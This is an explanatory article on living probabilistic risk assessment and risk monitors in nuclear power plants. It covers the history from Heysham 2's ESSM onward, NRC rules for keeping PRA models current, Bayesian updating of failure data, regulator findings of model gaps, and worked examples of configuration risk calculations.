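# Living Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Risk Monitors in Nuclear Plant Operation

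## Reactor risk models and the move from fixed studies to daily use

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating how often a complex installation will have a serious accident and which combinations of failures would cause it. For a nuclear power plant, the result is a computer model that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency of each. Outside the United States, engineers usually call the method probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Analysts spent years on each of the early models, published a report and then left the model unchanged. Since the late 1980s, a growing number of plants have kept the model up to date and consulted it before taking a pump or a generator out of service.

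### What the model contains

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive products in the fuel continue to decay, and much of a plant's safety equipment is there to remove that heat. Designers install two, three or more sets of this equipment. Each complete set of pump, valves, controls and power supply is called a train, and two trains are redundant if either could do the job alone.

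An accident sequence begins with an initiating event, a disturbance such as loss of the electricity grid that shuts the reactor down and requires safety equipment to operate. An event tree then branches according to whether each safety function works, such as whether the emergency diesel generators start or a steam-driven pump delivers water. Every path ends in either a safe state or damaged fuel. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it down to its possible causes. For example, emergency power fails if diesel A and diesel B both fail, and diesel A fails if it does not start or if its cooling-water valve sticks. The smallest failures in the model are called basic events, and each has its own probability. In the safety report on the UK EPR, a reactor design for Britain, EDF Energy uses fault trees to estimate the probability that a system fails, and event trees to estimate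 how often each initiating event would lead to core damage.

Software solves the trees together to produce cut sets. Each cut set is an initiating event combined with just enough hardware failures or human errors to cause core damage. The sum of all the cut set frequencies closely approximates the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel.

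A hypothetical plant illustrates the arithmetic. It loses grid power once every twenty years on average, and its only backup is two diesel generators. Each generator fails on demand 2% of the time and spends 1% of the year in maintenance, but the two are never in maintenance together. There is also a 0.06% chance of a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both.

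| Combination of events | Arithmetic | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, both diesels fail independently | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Grid lost, both diesels fail from a shared cause | 0.05 × 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| Grid lost, one diesel in maintenance, the other fails (two cut sets) | 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Total | | 0.00007 |

Real plants have more lines of defence than this, but a shared cause of failure often dominates their risk too. A preliminary study by Shvirayev and colleagues, published in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Advances in reliability analysis and probabilistic safety assessment for nuclear power reactors* (1994), put the CDF for unit 4 of Russia's Balakovo plant at 0.000019 a year. About two thirds of that came from long losses of power in which all three diesels failed. Common-cause failures, in which one fault can disable all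 the redundant trains, were the main contributor overall.

A second measure, the large early release frequency, counts only accidents in which a lot of radioactivity escapes before people nearby have time to leave. An accident that melts the core but leaves the containment building intact adds to the CDF but not to this second measure. If a steam generator tube also breaks, it opens a path around the containment, and the accident can add to both.

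### The rules for taking equipment out of service

At first, neither number had much to do with the rules on equipment outages. Those rules are in the technical specifications, the licence conditions that specify which equipment must work while the reactor runs and what the operators must do when it does not. If one of two diesels breaks down, the specifications might allow three days to repair it before the reactor must be shut down. This time limit is called the completion time, or the allowed outage time in older documents. British gas-cooled reactors work under the same kind of rule. *Tech Spec Optimisation at Torness Nuclear Plant* (Rowlands, 2019) describes technical specifications as the means of controlling how much equipment is unavailable in normal operation.

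Most of these limits came from engineering judgement and from deterministic analysis, which checks whether the plant survives a prescribed set of accidents without considering how likely they are. Samanta, Kim and Vesely pointed out in *Risk-Based Configuration Control*, a 1992 paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, that the specifications forbid certain simultaneous outages of redundant equipment but otherwise set a separate time limit for each item. Two components in different systems can both be out within their own limits, even if losing both removes most of the plant's protection. The specifications can also be too strict about equipment that hardly matters. The usual final remedy, shutting the reactor down, is not always the safe choice, since a shutdown itself relies on the equipment that removes heat.

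Samanta and colleagues used a plant's PRA to estimate how much such combinations affect risk. In their analysis, the risk of a configuration (the set of equipment available or out of service at a given moment) depends on what is out, what remains to back it up, how long the state lasts and how often it recurs. Core damage frequency rose as more components went out, but the expected yearly risk from those configurations fell because several simultaneous outages were so rare. The lower yearly risk is reassuring only if the combinations occur at the rate the analysis assumed. A maintenance planner who deliberately schedules three jobs for the same day changes that rate.

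### Two ways for a study to go out of date

A plant's risk model becomes outdated over the years as engineers replace equipment, managers rewrite procedures, failure records accumulate, and analysts learn more about how accidents unfold. The resulting error can be large. In the Balakovo study, the CDF was more than twenty times higher when the analysts left out a set of accident-management measures, such as an extra way of supplying water to the steam generators. A model built before the plant adopted those measures would overstate the CDF by that factor.

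A plant's configuration changes from day to day, but a fixed study averages over maintenance. The invented plant above has a CDF of 0.00007 a year, but it hardly ever operates at that level. With both diesels available, the figure is 0.00005. When diesel A is out for maintenance, it rises to about 0.001, twenty times the figure with both available. If diesel B were taken out as well, it would be 0.05, equivalent to one core-damage accident every twenty years. The average is useful for deciding whether to buy a third diesel, but it is of little use to a shift manager deciding whether to start work on diesel B. *Development and Application of an Operational Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a paper about Ontario Power Generation's plants, makes the same distinction and uses the word "operationalizing" for turning the averaged model into one that fits the plant's actual state.

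That work involves more than entering which pump is out of service, because analysts building a fixed study take shortcuts that don't affect the total risk. IAEA's *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) gives the example of a reactor with three steam generators, where analysts commonly assign every tube rupture to one generator. The total frequency is right, but the model has three times as many ruptures as it should in that generator and none in the other two, which distorts the ranking of valves and pumps by importance. Some early studies also left out common-cause failures or the mistakes that maintenance staff make before an accident begins. The IAEA judged such studies unsuitable for planning maintenance.

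Living PRAs and risk monitors address different kinds of ageing. A living PRA is one that analysts revise as the plant, its data and the methods change, with documentation good enough to trace each part of the model to a plant document or a stated assumption. A risk monitor is software that uses this model to recalculate the risk more often, for the equipment available now or for a configuration someone is planning.

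"Updated" can refer to a risk monitor's model or to its record of the plant's configuration, and the IAEA distinguishes the two in a footnote. It uses "updating" for revising the monitor's models and data, which happens at the same intervals as for the living PRA. Recording that a pump has gone out of service is "reconfiguration", which may happen every day. A monitor's display can therefore look current because staff reconfigured it an hour ago, even if nobody has updated the model for years.

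The Nordic report *Safety Evaluation by Living Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Johanson and Holmberg, 1994) added risk follow-up as a third use of the same model, alongside long-term safety planning, which needs the nominal risk, and risk monitoring, which needs the risk at this instant. In risk follow-up, analysts run past outages and incidents through the model to see what risk the plant actually ran. This also gives them some check on how good the model is.

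### From the Reactor Safety Study to Heysham 2

The first full PRA of nuclear plants was the American Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it from 1972 to 1975, analyzing the Surry and Peach Bottom plants. According to *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* (2024), the industry began to use its methods seriously only after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every utility for a systematic study of its own plants, and by 1992 the utilities had completed 74 studies for the country's 106 reactors.

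Many of these studies were still shelved once they were finished. V. Joksimovich, a risk analyst writing in the IAEA's 1994 volume, complained that some utilities did the work purely as a licensing necessity, and that their models covered the hardware adequately but neglected the plant's operating history. One early attempt to bring results closer to the people running the plant was PRISIM, a personal-computer program for applying PRA results to safety management, whose screens were shown in the IAEA Bulletin (1989). British plants were the first to recalculate their risk as equipment was taken out of service and returned.

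Operators at Heysham 2, a station with two advanced gas-cooled reactors on the Lancashire coast, began using the Essential Systems Status Monitor (ESSM) before the reactors first raised power. B.E. Horne of Nuclear Electric, which ran the station, described the ESSM at a meeting in Vienna in June 1990, in a paper published in the IAEA's *Use of probabilistic safety assessment to evaluate nuclear power plant technical specifications* (1991). By the time of the meeting, operators had used it for about two years, which fits the 1988 date that later histories give for the first risk monitors. The *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* also gives 1988 for Torness, Heysham's sister station in Scotland, which Horne's paper does not cover.

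The ESSM was built for maintenance with the reactor at power. Heysham 2 has eleven essential systems for cooling the reactor after a shutdown, from gas circulators to boiler feed pumps. All of them are redundant, and many share electrical supplies. The older British practice was to work out permitted outages before the station opened and print them as operating instructions. To keep the instructions short, their writers treated each system largely in isolation and ruled out complicated combinations that a fuller analysis would have allowed. The ESSM's model had about 500 grouped components, which gives roughly 125,000 possible pairs of outages and more than 20 million sets of three, too many to print. Unplanned breakdowns during planned work made the problem harder.

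The designers considered three kinds of computer aid. The first was a searchable store of combinations assessed in advance, which would have been easy to install but useless for any combination not already in it. The second solved one very large model beforehand and adjusted the answer as equipment went out, which worked only for a few simultaneous outages. They chose the third and most ambitious, which solved the station's fault trees afresh for each configuration. The ESSM took about three minutes to complete a full assessment, compared with tens of hours for conventional programs.

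An operator entered which equipment was out of service, and the software first checked fixed rules, including one that the remaining systems must still cope if one more thing failed. Then it calculated the accident frequency and assigned the configuration to a category. Normal maintenance could raise the frequency up to tenfold and continue more or less indefinitely. Urgent maintenance, for unplanned breakdowns, could raise it up to about a hundredfold for no longer than 36 hours. If a configuration broke the fixed rules, operators had to act immediately to restore equipment or shut down. Once a year the station was to add up the risk it had run and compare the total with its safety case.

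Two sample assessments in Horne's paper show why combinations needed this treatment. In the first, ten items are out of service, the configuration passes the fixed rules, and the calculated frequency is 0.000093 a year. In the second, the same ten items and two more are out of service, the configuration fails the rules, and the frequency is about ten times higher, at 0.00096 a year. A list of single-item limits would not have shown this increase.

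The control-room screen showed operators only the category and advice on which equipment to restore first, while these figures went into logs for the annual audit. The meeting's summary describes the ESSM as an aid to judgement and not a decision tool, which seems slightly at odds with a screen that showed a result without the calculation behind it. Nuclear Electric also intended the station to use the ESSM in place of conventional technical specifications, so it had to satisfy the regulator about the code's verification, its security and what staff would do if the computer failed. The government was more guarded about a later monitor called STATUS. According to Hansard (1993), it told Parliament that the system would augment administrative procedures and was "neither a protection nor a control system".

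Horne reported simpler instructions and more freedom in planning maintenance, but gave no figures for either and worked for the company that had built the tool. The calculated frequency also left out internal and external hazards, which would include fires and floods. The fixed rules covered these instead.

### The spread of monitors to 2003

At the same Vienna meeting, J.-P. Sursock and D. True, speaking for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, saw technical and institutional obstacles to real-time risk monitors in the United States. EPRI was developing a computerised adviser loaded with configuration controls worked out in advance, an approach similar to the one Heysham's designers had rejected as too inflexible. According to the IAEA's summary of the meeting, PRA cannot usefully evaluate some 70 to 80% of the limits in technical specifications.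 This limitation still applies, so even an excellent risk monitor cannot replace most of those limits.

In the United States, the economics of maintenance brought risk models into daily use. Plants may keep a safety component out of service for up to its completion time, and they began to use that time deliberately for maintenance. Weglian (2026) explains in *Configuration Risk Management*, an EPRI tutorial, that work done while the reactor runs need not lengthen the next refuelling outage, so the plant sells more electricity. But this also means that a plant may have several components out of service at once at full power. Plants needed a way to check these combinations, and a 1999 NRC rulemaking then required a risk assessment before such work.

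Among the American tools of the 1990s, Safety Monitor and EPRI's EOOS ("equipment out of service") recalculated the core damage frequency from the plant's PRA. ORAM, also from EPRI, began as an aid for refuelling outages, when the reactor is shut down and the main concern is whether cooling and power supplies remain available. A companion program, Sentinel, extended it to operation at power. Germany had SAIS and Japan had LIPSAS. EPRI has since completely reversed its position, and Weglian manages its current monitor, Phoenix.

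Korea's atomic energy institute had a program called PEPSI by 1992, and the institute's paper in the IAEA's 1994 volume reproduces a sample screen. The screen shows pumps from three different safety systems on the repair list, a risk of 25 times the baseline, and the status "SAFE". Weglian now gives example thresholds in which 20 times the baseline is red, a condition no plant enters voluntarily. Calculating the risk was easier than agreeing on what action it should require, which took longer.

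International bodies were by then treating the subject as a field of its own. In February 1991 a group of experts under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) completed an 81-page report, which the agency published as *Living probabilistic safety assessment for nuclear power plant management* (Bonaca, 1992). The report's title and Horne's use of the term "living model" in 1990 show that the living PSA began before 1995, the approximate date given in the *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power*.

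The best count of monitors comes from the NEA's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers*, published in 2005. The number grew from the first installations in 1988 to more than 110 by the end of 2003, and the agency expected over 150 once those in development entered service. The count is now more than twenty years old, and it covers installations, one of which can serve two reactors, as at Heysham. The British pioneers were still using risk monitors at Torness, Heysham 2 and Sizewell B in November 2022, when inspectors from the ONR (2023), Britain's nuclear regulator, visited Torness.

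## Keeping the risk model true to the plant

A risk monitor uses the plant's PRA, so an error in the PRA carries over into every configuration that depends on it. The procedures for keeping the PRA matched to the plant are called PRA configuration control. They protect the model of record, the approved version of the PRA currently used for plant decisions.

### What the standard and the guide require

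The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a joint standard for PRAs. It specifies what a sound model must contain and largely leaves the choice of method to the analyst. Its section on configuration control requires the PRA to stay close enough to the plant as built and operated "to support the applications for which it is being used". A plant that uses its PRA only to decide how often to test valves can therefore tolerate gaps that would be serious at a plant that also uses it to calculate repair deadlines.

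*Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, explains how the NRC applies the standard. Under the guide, plant staff must monitor the inputs to the PRA, consider the combined effect of changes not yet in the model, control the versions of the computer codes, decide when the model needs updating, and obtain a peer review of any upgrade. A technical requirement counts as met if the plant has met it for most of its systems and the exceptions are isolated oversights, so a model that complies with the standard can be wrong about a particular pump. The plant must still correct each oversight or show that it is irrelevant to the decision at hand.

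A plant's licence can make a regulatory guide binding, although guides are not law in themselves and a plant may otherwise use another method if the NRC finds it adequate. The NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* for the TSTF-591 proposal is a template for approving a licence amendment that does this. The amendment adds a technical specification requiring plants that calculate their own repair deadlines to maintain and upgrade their models by the processes in the 2020 guide.

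The NRC's endorsement trails the standard by some years. ASME (2024) issued a new edition in March 2024, but as of August 2025 the 2020 guide was still the latest revision in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. That revision endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, along with a 2017 alternative for earthquakes.

### From a plant change to a new model of record

The update cycle begins when analysts receive information about the plant. The NRC's guide groups this information under design, operations, maintenance and engineering. Analysts must also follow industry experience, meaning failures and warnings from other plants. Design changes are the easiest to catch because an engineer fills in a checklist for them, and certain answers mean that a PRA engineer must also review the change.

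Changes in operations are easier to miss. Suppose a revised emergency procedure adds a step before operators start a pump. The hardware is the same, but the operators are less likely to finish in time, so the model's human error probability should rise. Maintenance records show how long equipment was out of service and which failures staff found. The guide also calls for analysts to walk through the plant, since some of what they need to know is not on any drawing.

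Analysts enter each item in a change log. Some plants keep a dedicated database for this, and others use the corrective action programme, the plant's general system for tracking faults. The analysts decide whether each entry affects the PRA and, if so, whether it can wait for the next scheduled update. Many entries do wait, although analysts may already have added them to a working copy of the PRA, leaving the model of record unchanged.

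Waiting to update the model is risky because small changes add up. If twenty pending changes would each raise the core damage frequency by 1%, none would justify an early update on its own, but together they would raise it by about a fifth. Under the guide, plants therefore consider the cumulative effect of pending changes between updates, and address any change that would alter a decision before making that decision.

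The next step is to classify the change as maintenance or as an upgrade. "Maintenance" here means upkeep of the model and has nothing to do with work on pumps. A change is an upgrade if it does any of three things:

- it introduces a method that the plant's PRA has not used before;
- it applies an existing method in a different context;
- it brings into play a requirement of the standard that did not previously apply, as happens when analysts add a model of a new hazard.

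Every other change to the model is maintenance. The classification does not depend on how much a change affects the result. New failure data that double the core damage frequency count as maintenance if the analysts process them in the usual way, while a first model of external flooding counts as an upgrade even if it adds almost nothing to that frequency.

A change classed as maintenance needs no new peer review, on the reasoning that earlier reviewers have already examined the method and the plant's staff have shown they can apply it. An upgrade needs a peer review before the plant relies on the new model, but the review covers only the changed parts and the requirements that apply to them. Reviewers must have done the kind of analysis they are reviewing, and they may not review their own work or work that they or their direct manager supervised. They record their criticisms as "facts and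 observations". The standard does not require the plant to resolve all of these before using the PRA, but under the guide the plant must assess how each open finding affects a given use.

These reviewers come from the industry, and according to the guide, their work removes the need for NRC staff to examine the base model in depth. The staff focus on key assumptions and on problems the peer reviewers raised. If the peer reviewers miss a gap, the NRC may not look for it.

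Methods that are new to nuclear PRA go through two reviews, one of the method and one of the plant's use of it. If the review of the method leaves a significant finding open, the plant may not use the method in a PRA that supports a licensing application. Under the NRC's template, a plant must also send the agency a report before it first uses such a method to calculate a repair deadline, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

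After changing the model, analysts solve all of it again, compare the results with the old ones and document what changed. The records must let someone else reproduce the results. The utility then approves the new version as the model of record, and its staff update the risk monitor's model to match.

### How often the update must happen

The deadline for this cycle depends on what the plant uses its PRA for. Antonios Zoulis, chief of the NRC's PRA oversight branch, set out the rules for four programmes in an appendix to a memo, *Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations* (2023). Only two of these programmes have a fixed interval.

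| Programme | What it lets the plant do | Longest interval for PRA upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Section 50.69 of the NRC's rules | Match the special treatment of equipment to its importance for safety | Two refuelling outages |
| Risk-informed completion times | Calculate repair deadlines from the PRA | Two refuelling cycles |
| NFPA 805, a fire protection standard | Make some changes to fire protection without asking the NRC first | None stated |
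| Surveillance frequency control | Change how often it tests equipment | None stated |

American reactors usually refuel every 18 or 24 months, so two cycles take three or four years. Plants in the other two programmes must also keep their PRAs representative, but they have no set deadline. If staff find an error that significantly affects calculated completion times, they must correct it as soon as practicable rather than wait for the regular update.

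Section 50.69 is worded more loosely than the table suggests. The plant must review changes and experience at least once every two outages, but it must update the PRA only "as appropriate". The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, lists section 50.69 among the rules to be amended in a package on fuel enrichment, but mentions no change to the review interval. The agency expects to publish the final rule in December 2026. Reactors with the newer combined licence, such as Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, must also upgrade their PRAs every four years under a separate requirement.

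### Turning failure records into probabilities

Much of a routine update consists of new failure data. A single plant has too little experience to estimate most failure probabilities from its own records. For example, a valve that has opened all 50 times operators needed it surely still has a failure probability above zero. Analysts therefore start with industry-wide data on similar equipment and use Bayes' theorem to adjust the estimate with the plant's own records.

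For equipment that either works or fails when called on, analysts commonly describe their initial knowledge with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and it carries about as much weight as a record of a failures in a + b demands. Its density at a failure probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The chance of seeing k failures in n independent demands is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

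In a hypothetical case, industry experience with a type of diesel generator gives a prior of Beta(1, 199), which has a mean of 0.005. The plant's diesels have since had 400 demands to start. The table shows the results if analysts record either two or six failures in those demands.

| Failures in 400 demands | Plant's raw rate | Updated distribution | Updated mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
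| 2 | 0.005 | Beta(3, 597) | 0.0050 | 0.0014 to 0.0105 |
| 6 | 0.015 | Beta(7, 593) | 0.0117 | 0.0055 to 0.0197 |

With two failures, the plant's record matches the industry's, so the mean does not change, although the analysts can be more confident in it. With six, the mean more than doubles but stays below the plant's raw rate of 0.015, because the prior still has a third of the weight (200 notional demands against 400 real ones).

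The choice of prior therefore determines how much a counting error matters. If the analysts had given the industry record ten times the weight, with a prior of Beta(10, 1990), six failures would have moved the mean only to 16/2400, or 0.0067. A heavy prior makes the estimate less sensitive to chance failures and recording errors, but it also hides real deterioration in a diesel.

The difference between 0.005 and 0.0117 directly changes the calculated risk of a configuration. For the invented two-diesel plant, with 0.05 grid losses a year and one diesel in maintenance, the core damage frequency would be 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.00025 a year, if two failures are counted, and 0.00058 a year if six are counted.

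### Eight visits by the regulator

At one American plant, the NRC found that analysts had recorded two failures of the emergency diesel generators in the notebook that feeds the PRA. For the same period, an industry database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations listed six functional failures, which the plant itself had reported.

The discrepancy came to light during eight visits that Zoulis reported in June 2023. The NRC checked a plant's PRA when approving a risk-informed programme, but had no routine inspection afterwards to confirm that the model still matched the plant. An NRC working group formed in January 2021 to address this gap, and it arranged the visits with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The visits were voluntary and were not inspections. Teams of four NRC staff generally spent a week at each plant, or at the company offices where its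 PRA engineers worked. They concentrated on how staff kept the model current and did not re-examine its overall quality. All eight plants used their PRAs to set test intervals, and five used them to calculate repair deadlines.

All eight plants had procedures that met the intent of the standard's section on configuration control, and the NRC judged that the plants were following them well enough to support their programmes. Since the plants had volunteered, they may well have been better than average.

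The NRC was worried that documentation was thin and that plants depended too much on what particular people knew. Most plants had a well-defined process for informing PRA staff of engineering changes. Information from operations, maintenance and other plants reached them less formally, through the skill of individual PRA engineers, their relationships with colleagues and owners' group meetings. The memo's summary says this informality existed at "some" of the plants, but its detailed account says "most". It was also unclear whether plants checked which requirements of the standard each change affected. This is worrying because that check can determine whether a change counts as an upgrade and so needs a peer review.

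#### The missing diesel failures

The team first checked two additional diesel generators that the plant had installed for further backup power. It chose them for their high Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the calculated risk that comes from cut sets containing a given failure. The notebook, dated June 2020, listed no failures for these generators, while the industry database listed one. Plant staff explained that for equipment outside a certain set of NRC performance indicators, PRA engineers collected failures by surveying the engineers responsible for each system. The team then widened its check to the emergency diesels and found the discrepancy between two failures and six. The memo gives no separate explanation for that gap.

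Two and six may both be correct, because the two counts need not cover the same kinds of failure. The database entries were functional failures under the Maintenance Rule, the NRC's rule on maintenance effectiveness. A PRA analyst counts only failures that match a basic event, such as a diesel failing to start on demand or stopping while it runs. A functional failure might not match if the fault was in a part that the model treats as a separate component, or if it would not have stopped the diesel from doing its job in an accident. This may explain some or all of the four extra failures. The NRC objected that nobody had recorded why they were left out, so neither its staff nor the plant's next analyst could tell whether they had been excluded deliberately or their records had been lost.

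#### Gaps in the model's logic

The PRA also contained a different sort of error involving the same additional diesels. It assumed that one was enough, but an automatic controller would connect them to the plant's safety equipment only if both were running. One could be enough only if operators followed an emergency procedure to override the controller and then took further steps to restore power. The PRA contained no event for a failure of the controller or for operators failing to take these steps, so in effect it put the chance of their getting this wrong in a blackout at zero.

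Two other gaps concerned auxiliary feedwater, the system that supplies the steam generators when the normal supply fails. One plant had altered a drain in the room of its steam-driven feedwater pump, so that this room and the motor-driven pump's room now drained to a common pit. A major flood in the turbine building threatened both rooms. Float check valves in the drains of the motor-driven pump's room were supposed to stop water from coming up, but the flooding model had no event for their failure to close. Plant staff had noticed and logged the problem. The plant's analysts argued that a large flood combined with a stuck valve was improbable, and that flood models do not usually include the failure of barriers. They may well be right about the frequency, but the NRC pursued the issue because the feedwater system was so important to the plant's calculated risk, and because a flood that gets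 past the valves could disable the steam-driven and motor-driven pumps at once.

In the other case, a plant had replaced a check valve on the suction side of a steam-driven feedwater pump. The fault tree had no event for this valve failing to close, and the analysts had assumed, without documenting a reason, that if one pump failed, water meant for the other would not be diverted through the failed pump's lines. No one reviewed the replacement for its effect on the PRA, because the plant's procedure exempted like-for-like replacements. The exemption is sensible, since an identical valve changes nothing, but it means that an update cycle driven by plant changes will not reveal mistakes that have been in the model from the start. Those have to be found by peer reviewers or by someone who opens the fault tree for another reason.

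The plants entered these issues in their corrective action programmes. The memo gives no recalculated core damage frequency for any of the gaps in this group, so they show how errors persist in a well-run programme but not how large the errors are.

#### Old data and an unexamined effect on deadlines

One plant last updated its PRA data in 2016, using its own records from January 2010 to January 2016 and industry-wide failure rates from 2010. The newest data were therefore more than seven years old when the memo came out. The plant said it had put off the next update because its staff were busy introducing risk-informed completion times and the section 50.69 programme, both of which rely on the PRA. It had assessed the delay qualitatively and concluded that data updates typically do not change the results much.

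This claim is plausible for the total core damage frequency, because a plant's model contains many failure probabilities, some of which will have risen and others fallen, and strong priors keep many of them from changing much. It is much less convincing for a single important component, as the diesel example shows, and the plant offered no calculation. The NRC also regards data updates as the way to find out whether equipment is performing as the PRA assumed when the agency approved the plant's programmes, so a prediction that the new data will make little difference cannot replace an update.

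Zoulis says that section 50.69 required the update within two refuelling outages. The appendix to the same memo gives the looser wording, under which the plant could perhaps have argued that it had reviewed the matter and decided no update was needed. The visit was not an inspection, so nobody had to settle the question.

The team also found a weakness in how this plant treated open-phase conditions. Grid power arrives on three conductors. If one fails and the other two stay live, motors in several safety trains can trip or overheat while the plant's protective equipment still indicates that the supply is available. The NRC had warned the industry about this in 2012. This plant had assessed the effect on its PRA, which another of the plants had never done, and found only a small change in the core damage frequency of its model of record. But it had not evaluated the effect on its risk-informed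 completion times. The NRC thought this mattered because the plant's procedures allowed a single source of grid power to feed several trains.

The yearly average can hide such an effect. Suppose an open phase leads to core damage only while a certain diesel is out for repair, which is 1% of the year, and that it then adds 0.00001 a year to the core damage frequency. The yearly average rises by only 0.0000001, which an analyst could reasonably dismiss. But the deadline for repairing the diesel depends on the risk while it is out, when the addition is a hundred times larger.

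## How a risk monitor calculates the risk of the day

A risk monitor calculates the risk while a diesel generator is out of service by changing a few inputs in the plant's PRA and solving the model again. Weglian names Phoenix, Paragon and RiskWatcher as products that do this for nuclear plants. The calculation is largely the same in each, and much of the difficulty is in deciding which inputs to change.

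### From the control room to the model

*Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (Moreno, Tirsun and Trull, 2019) describes a two-reactor American plant that uses EPRI's older program EOOS as its risk monitor. If a diesel fails during the night shift, the senior reactor operator opens EOOS in the control room and adds the diesel to a list of active items. A mapping database links each item on the list to one or more basic events. The software changes those events in the fault trees and recalculates the CDF and the large early release frequency.

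The operator first has to decide whether the equipment is unavailable. A component can be inoperable under the technical specifications and still perform the function credited in the PRA. It can also count as available if an operator can restore it promptly by following a few simple steps in a written procedure, with no diagnosis or repair. A disassembled pump is unavailable, but a valve shut for a test may count as available if someone is standing beside it with instructions to open it.

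Analysts have to make similar judgements when they build the mapping database. RiskWatcher users at Ringhals 3 and 4 in Sweden can choose from more than 1,000 components, according to *Risk Assessment of Outage Plans at Ringhals NPP Using RiskWatcher* (Bjereld, 2019). Some of these can fail in more than one way. A relief valve may fail to open when pressure rises or fail to close afterwards, and "out of service" could mean either. The Ringhals analysts chose failure to open. For small circuit breakers, they cautiously assumed that the whole cabinet fails. A bad choice will make the calculated risk wrong every time that component goes out of service, and the operator has no easy way of noticing.

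The software represents a diesel under repair by setting its basic event to true, which means that the failure has already happened. Setting an event to false rules the failure out. The software can also give an event a new probability when conditions only make the failure more or less likely, such as the time since the last test. If a diesel's average failure probability of 0.02 came entirely from faults that develop while it stands idle, and staff tested it every month, the probability would be close to zero just after a test and about 0.04 just before the next. An undated article on an early version of RiskWatcher, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, describes test worth, the factor by which the risk would fall if staff carried out a particular test now.

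The monitor also needs data on how the plant is lined up, such as which pump is running and which is on standby. Analysts build these alignments into the fault trees as house events, which act as switches that connect or disconnect whole branches. The Ringhals model has 13 groups of house events, including some for the electrical supplies and the standby salt-water pumps.

At Moreno's plant, each reactor has its own model, and the two models are not linked. When a system that serves both reactors goes out of service, someone has to enter the outage in both. If they forget the second entry, the second reactor's calculated risk stays too low.

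### A worked example

This example uses another invented plant, which has two diesels like the earlier one and also a turbine-driven pump that runs on the reactor's own steam. The plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year. Diesels A and B each fail independently with a probability of 0.02, and a common cause disables both with a probability of 0.0005. The pump fails with a probability of 0.05. After a loss of offsite power, the core is damaged only if both diesels and the pump fail. All other accidents together add 5e-6 (five in a million, in the notation PRA software uses) a year to the core damage frequency.

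| Equipment out of service | Core damage after loss of offsite power, per year | Total CDF per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 × (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.0005) × 0.05 = 1.35e-6 | 6.35e-6 |
| Diesel A | 0.03 × 0.0205 × 0.05 = 3.1e-5 | 3.6e-5 |
| Turbine-driven pump | 0.03 × (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.0005) = 2.7e-5 | 3.2e-5 |
| Diesel A and the pump | 0.03 × 0.0205 = 6.2e-4 | 6.2e-4 |

When diesel A is out for planned maintenance, diesel B's failure probability is 0.0205. This is the 0.02 probability that B fails independently plus 0.0005 for shared causes, which could still disable B during A's maintenance.

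Taking diesel A out of service adds 2.9e-5 to the CDF, and taking the pump out adds 2.6e-5. Taking both out at once adds 6.1e-4, about eleven times the sum of the separate increases (5.5e-5), because the diesels and the pump back each other up and their failure probabilities multiply.

The monitor also ranks equipment by importance, and the ranking changes with the configuration. One common measure is risk achievement worth, the risk with a component failed divided by the present risk. Losing diesel B would multiply the CDF by 5.6 with everything available, but by 42 with diesel A already out, so B is now the most important machine to keep people away from. With A out, the pump's Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the total risk that involves its failure, rises from 21% to 86%.

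A related measure, restoration worth, helps staff decide what to repair first. If diesel A and the pump are both out, returning the diesel to service cuts the CDF by a factor of 19, and returning the pump cuts it by a factor of 17. The two factors are close, so the crew should probably start with whichever they can fix sooner.

In Phoenix, dials can show the current risk as a multiple of the baseline. For this plant they would read 5.6 with diesel A out and 98 with the pump out as well. Another meter adds up the extra risk over time, and a status panel shows which safety functions the plant has lost or weakened. Plants convert the numbers into colour bands, each with required precautions.

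### Solving the model again or reusing old cut sets

The invented plant has so few cut sets that the arithmetic fits in a table. A real model is far larger. *A rapid modeling method and accuracy criteria for common-cause failures* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes work on a Chinese plant's model with 48 event trees and 1,599 fault trees. Software cannot list every cut set of a model that size, so it discards those below a chosen frequency, a step called truncation.

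A risk monitor can save time by solving the model once, storing the cut sets above the cut-off, and changing the failure probabilities in the stored list whenever equipment goes out of service. But the list leaves out cut sets that were negligible when everything was working. Suppose the cut-off is 1e-9 a year and a cut set that includes the failure of diesel A has a frequency of 8e-10. The software drops it. When diesel A goes out of service, its failure probability rises from 0.02 to 1. The missing cut set should now have a frequency of 8e-10 ÷ 0.02, or 4e-8 a year, which is forty times the cut-off.

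One missing cut set of this size hardly matters, but a model may have dropped hundreds. A hundred of them would add 8e-8 to the invented plant's baseline, about 1%. With diesel A out, they would add 4e-6, roughly a tenth of the total. The stored list therefore understates the risk, especially when highly reliable equipment is out of service. If a component's failure probability is 0.001, taking it out of service multiplies the contribution of each discarded cut set that contains its failure by a thousand. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, advises analysts that they may need to solve the model again when they set the failure probability of such a component to 1.

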